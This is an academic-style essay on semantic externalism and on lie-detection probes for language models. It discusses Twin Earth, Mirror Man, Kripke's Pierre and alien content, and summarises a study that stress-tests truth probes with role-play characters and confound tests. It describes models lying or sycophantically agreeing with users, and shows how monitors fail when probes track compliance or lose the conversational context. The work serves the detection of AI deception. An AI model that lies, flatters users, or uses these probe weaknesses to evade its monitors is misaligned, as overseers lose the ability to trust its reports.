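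Fodor also saw that the rule does not determine whether a thought is true without the thinker's surroundings. The diagonal proposition avoids this problem because it has truth conditions of its own. But Ned Block and Stalnaker ask what has to stay the same from one row of the table to the next. If it is only the physical state, the same state in another thinker might mean that dogs have fur, and the table would need a row for that. If it is the wide content, the table loses its row for Twin Earth. If it is the narrow content, we have to know that content before we can build the table that was supposed to give it to us.

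Keeping a model's whole weight file the same doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English*, which has the same sentences as English but different meanings, would have the same one. The complete table for a model's "water" state would therefore include rows where the state has nothing to do with liquids. Oscar's table is more limited because his internal state includes sensations and habits, such as drinking when he is thirsty.

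We can sensibly treat narrowness as a matter of degree, as the encyclopedia suggests. One content is narrower than another if it takes stranger surroundings for a duplicate of the thinker to lack it. "The clear liquid around here" is narrower than "H2O", though a model trained on English* text would lack both. Researchers studying a model trained on ordinary English can ignore English*, so Chalmers's descriptions should serve them well even if they are not perfectly narrow.

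Some philosophers have identified narrow content with conceptual role, meaning a state's place in the thinker's reasoning. This leads to holism, the view that changing almost any belief changes the content of nearly all the others. Training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F would then change the content of its states about ovens and perhaps even water, so a probe could not find the same content before and after training. The rule avoids this problem because learning about cakes doesn't change the table for the flask. But filling in the table requires a theory of how surroundings determine wide content.

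Stalnaker has a more general doubt. He agrees that we need to describe the world as it is according to the thinker, but thinks that this view of the world also depends on the thinker's causal and social surroundings. That seems right about how a model acquires its view of the world, but an internalist can answer that the causes of a state need not be part of its content.

The most sustained attack on narrow content is a 2018 book by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. They imagine Mirror Man, whose brain has two symmetrical halves. He thinks "Kit is human" twice at the same moment, once with each half. One thought is about a person on his left, and the other is about a wax figure on his right. Because the halves are symmetrical, the two thoughts must have the same narrow content, but only the one about the person is true. So narrow content doesn't settle whether a thought is true, even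 when combined with facts about who is thinking, when and in which world.

A real case of this kind occurs when two users send a language model the same message at the same time about different people called Kit. One published reply to Mirror Man is that each half of his brain is a separate thinker. That is debatable for a brain, but it seems natural to treat two conversations as separate, since nothing computed in one affects the other.

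### Interpreting the whole system

Interpretationists such as Davidson and Lewis attribute beliefs and desires to a whole system in its surroundings, without first asking what any particular internal state represents. In the most familiar version, as Chalmers describes it in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, people have beliefs and desires such that their actions are likely to satisfy the desires if the beliefs are correct. The twin models can still have different beliefs on this view, so it is a rival to narrow content.

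The main difficulty is that too many interpretations fit a model's behaviour. Suppose a model tells a tourist who wants to see the Louvre to go to "Paris". This advice is reasonable if the model wants to help and believes that the Louvre is in Paris. It is just as reasonable if the model wants to help but believes that the Louvre is in Tokyo and that "Paris" is the name of Tokyo. An interpreter can add a principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make beliefs mostly true, but Chalmers reports that such additions have often failed to remove the underdetermination. The philosopher Robbie Williams tries to reduce it by starting from perception and action, whose content he explains with Neander's teleosemantics. This approach has much less to start from when a model only processes text.

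Interpretationists also have a reason to examine a model's internal states. Block imagined a giant look-up table that would behave just as we do because it stored a response for every situation. It would have all our dispositions and, most people think, none of our beliefs. Chalmers concludes that an interpreter needs constraints on internal states as well as behaviour, and probes could help supply them.

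For example, suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. It might believe this, or it might believe the capital is Canberra and agree only to please the user. If a probe scores "Canberra is the capital" highly, and interventions show that the model uses the probed state elsewhere, the evidence favours the Canberra belief. The probe would then be evidence about a belief that belongs to the whole system. By the same reasoning, one surprising score should not outweigh a lot of consistent behaviour.

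### What a lie detector has to compare

On a common definition, which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* traces to the philosopher Don Fallis, a model lies if it states something that it believes to be false. A detector therefore has to compare a statement with a belief. It may be able to do this without knowing which liquid or city either of them is about:

1. The model asserts a sentence.
2. At the same time, an internal state of the model evaluates that sentence as false.
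3. The same outside facts determine what the sentence means and what the internal state is about.
4. Therefore, whatever those facts are, the model has asserted something that it takes to be false.

Suppose both twin models say "The water in this lake is poisonous" and the probe gives this sentence a score of 0.06. The model on Earth has said that some H2O is poisonous while taking this to be false, and the model on Twin Earth has done the same with XYZ. Both have lied, and detecting the lie doesn't require knowing which planet the model is on. Similarly, an auditor can see that two columns of figures disagree without knowing the currency, as long as both columns use the same one.

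Burge applied similar reasoning to self-knowledge. Oscar can think that water is wet and then think "that thought was about water". Whatever makes the first thought about H2O does the same for the second, so the second thought is true, even though Oscar could not tell his thoughts from his counterpart's by introspection.

Matching statements to beliefs by wide content can even give the wrong answer about whether someone is lying. In Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France and believes what he would express as "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to London, learns English there and comes to believe what he would express in English as "London is not pretty". He never realizes that "Londres" and "London" are the same city. When he says "London is not pretty", he contradicts something he believes about that city, but he isn't lying.

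A language model could be in Pierre's position. Chalmers mentions experiments on editing stored facts in which a model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A detector that looked for any belief about the same thing might wrongly flag such a model as lying. A detector that scores the sentence the model just output would not make this mistake, so the comparison works best when it stays close to the model's own words.

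The most worrying premise is the one about outside facts, which can fail if the monitor moves the sentence out of its original conversation. Suppose a user says that Kit is a wax figure and the model replies "Kit is human." If the monitor copies the reply into an empty prompt to score it, the name no longer refers to the wax figure, so the score concerns a different claim or none. The monitor should instead read the activations from the original conversation.

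It may also fail while the content of a model's states is changing. If Oscar moved to Twin Earth for good, his thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ, and he would not notice. Something similar might happen to a model if its developers kept training it on text from a new community. For a while, its words might follow the new usage while some of its stored beliefs were still about the old subject.

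Finally, a model's words and internal states might get their content from different sources. On Grindrod's view, the model's sentences have their ordinary meanings because people already speak the language. But if *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right, the model's internal states represent what people believe. A score of 0.06 would then mean that people reject the sentence, and comparing the score with what the model said would reveal a conflict with public opinion instead of a lie.

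### Categories that match no human word

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider a more radical mismatch. They imagine an AI system that searches medical records, weather data and other sources to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease nobody has named yet, or it might cut across categories such as disease and violence so that no human description fits it. They call this alien content.

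A system that writes fluent English could still have alien internal states. Cappelen and Dever point out that a system could output "Lucie is high risk" and use those words to express a content of its own. Alien internal states would be enough to create a problem for lie detection, even if the words had their usual meanings.

Suppose a model sorts medicines using an internal category that agrees with "safe" for 970 out of 1,000 products. A probe trained on this category would appear to detect judgments about safety with 97 per cent accuracy. Suppose the model then outputs the statement that one of the other 30 products is safe, and the probe gives a low score. The statement may be true, and the model may have no belief about safety in our sense that the statement could contradict. The low score shows that the product falls outside a category that no one has a word for. More careful labelling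 of ordinary examples would not reveal the problem, because the two categories agree on them.

Researchers can investigate this problem from inside the model, unlike Twin Earth, because a model with an alien category will treat some products differently from a model with ours. Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to cope. With "bridging", people find a content of their own that is close enough to the alien one for their purpose. For example, "I am in pain" does not mean the same as "ouch", but it can stand in for it in a conversation. With "integration", people adopt the alien category and give it a name. Merely stipulating that "gloobish" means whatever makes the system's red light flash adds little understanding. To acquire the content itself, people might defer to the system as they defer to experts, though it is unclear whether they can defer to a system that may not know anything. They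 might also acquire it by interacting with the system for a time, if such interactions are what give its words their content.

A truth probe is a kind of bridge, and it could be good enough to detect lies about cities and sums. Relying on one is riskier for concepts such as harm. Cappelen and Dever note that an instruction never to injure a human being works only if the system shares our concept of injury.

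### Which thing the model means

After detecting that a model has lied, people often need to find out what the lie was about. Suppose a model manages equipment at two factories that each have a "valve 3", and a probe shows that it took its report "Valve 3 is closed" to be false. The probe's result is enough to raise an alarm, but someone has to know which valve to check. If the activations don't settle which one the model meant, the operators have to find out which factory's sensors and messages the report came from. Similarly, if a monitor detects a plan to harm someone called Greg, the people responding need to know which Greg is in danger.

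Wide content also matters when the worry is that users will be misled. A model trained mostly on American text might tell a parent in England that public schools charge no fees. In England, "public school" refers to certain expensive private schools, so the parent will come to believe something false. The model has said what it takes to be true, so a lie detector should not flag the statement. To notice the problem, a monitor needs information about how people in England use the phrase.

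### Probing for a default belief

Role-play also raises the question of whose beliefs a statement must contradict to count as a lie. In September 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* measured lies against a model's default belief, which is the one its ordinary assistant persona expresses. By this standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, although we would not normally call an actor a liar for doing the same. The paper justifies the standard on practical grounds, since users receive the same false information whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

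The researchers wrote system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, for 15 characters who reject established facts. These included a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. They collected 1,486 questions, such as whether the 1969 moon landing took place on a film set. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answered each question once as the usual assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses.

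In these data, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In three further tests, they set truth against a property that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
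- **Character's belief:** the prompt says that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves her free to give either answer.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" as the answer to 7 + 6.

The table gives the AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B for five of the nine earlier probes they tested and for a new probe of their own.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
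|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

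The probe based on "Did you lie?" seemed to work well, but it ranked most pairs the wrong way round when both answers followed the character's prompt. Nearly all the earlier probes failed the compliance test in Llama. They apparently detected whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincides with telling the truth in ordinary training data.

The new probe was trained on simple facts in chat form and on questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. Correct answers to these questions were still labeled honest, so neither obedience nor likelihood could predict the label. The probe's perfect results on the three special tests are therefore unsurprising. Its results with the characters are better evidence, because it had no training on role-play of this kind. Its average AUROC with the characters was at least 0.90 in all three models. But other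 confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Externalism does not explain these failures. Many of the probes failed even when both answers followed the same prompt and so shared the same model, training history and surroundings.

It might explain some of the remaining errors. The new probe did worst on a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter and on the *Star Trek* citizen, with AUROCs of about 0.89 in Llama. The researchers suggest that training text describes these worlds at such length that facts about them become entangled with facts about ours. Perhaps the sentences are also about different worlds. If a wizard says that winged horses are living animals, the statement may be about the wizard's world, where it is true, so it doesn't conflict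 with the assistant's denial, which is about ours. However, the probe did very well on a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, which counts against this as a general explanation.

The researchers also discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly. The default belief was therefore always true, so a probe for truth would have had the same results as a probe for default belief. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would distinguish the two. If a character answered such a question correctly, a probe for default belief should classify the answer as a lie, and a probe for truth should not.
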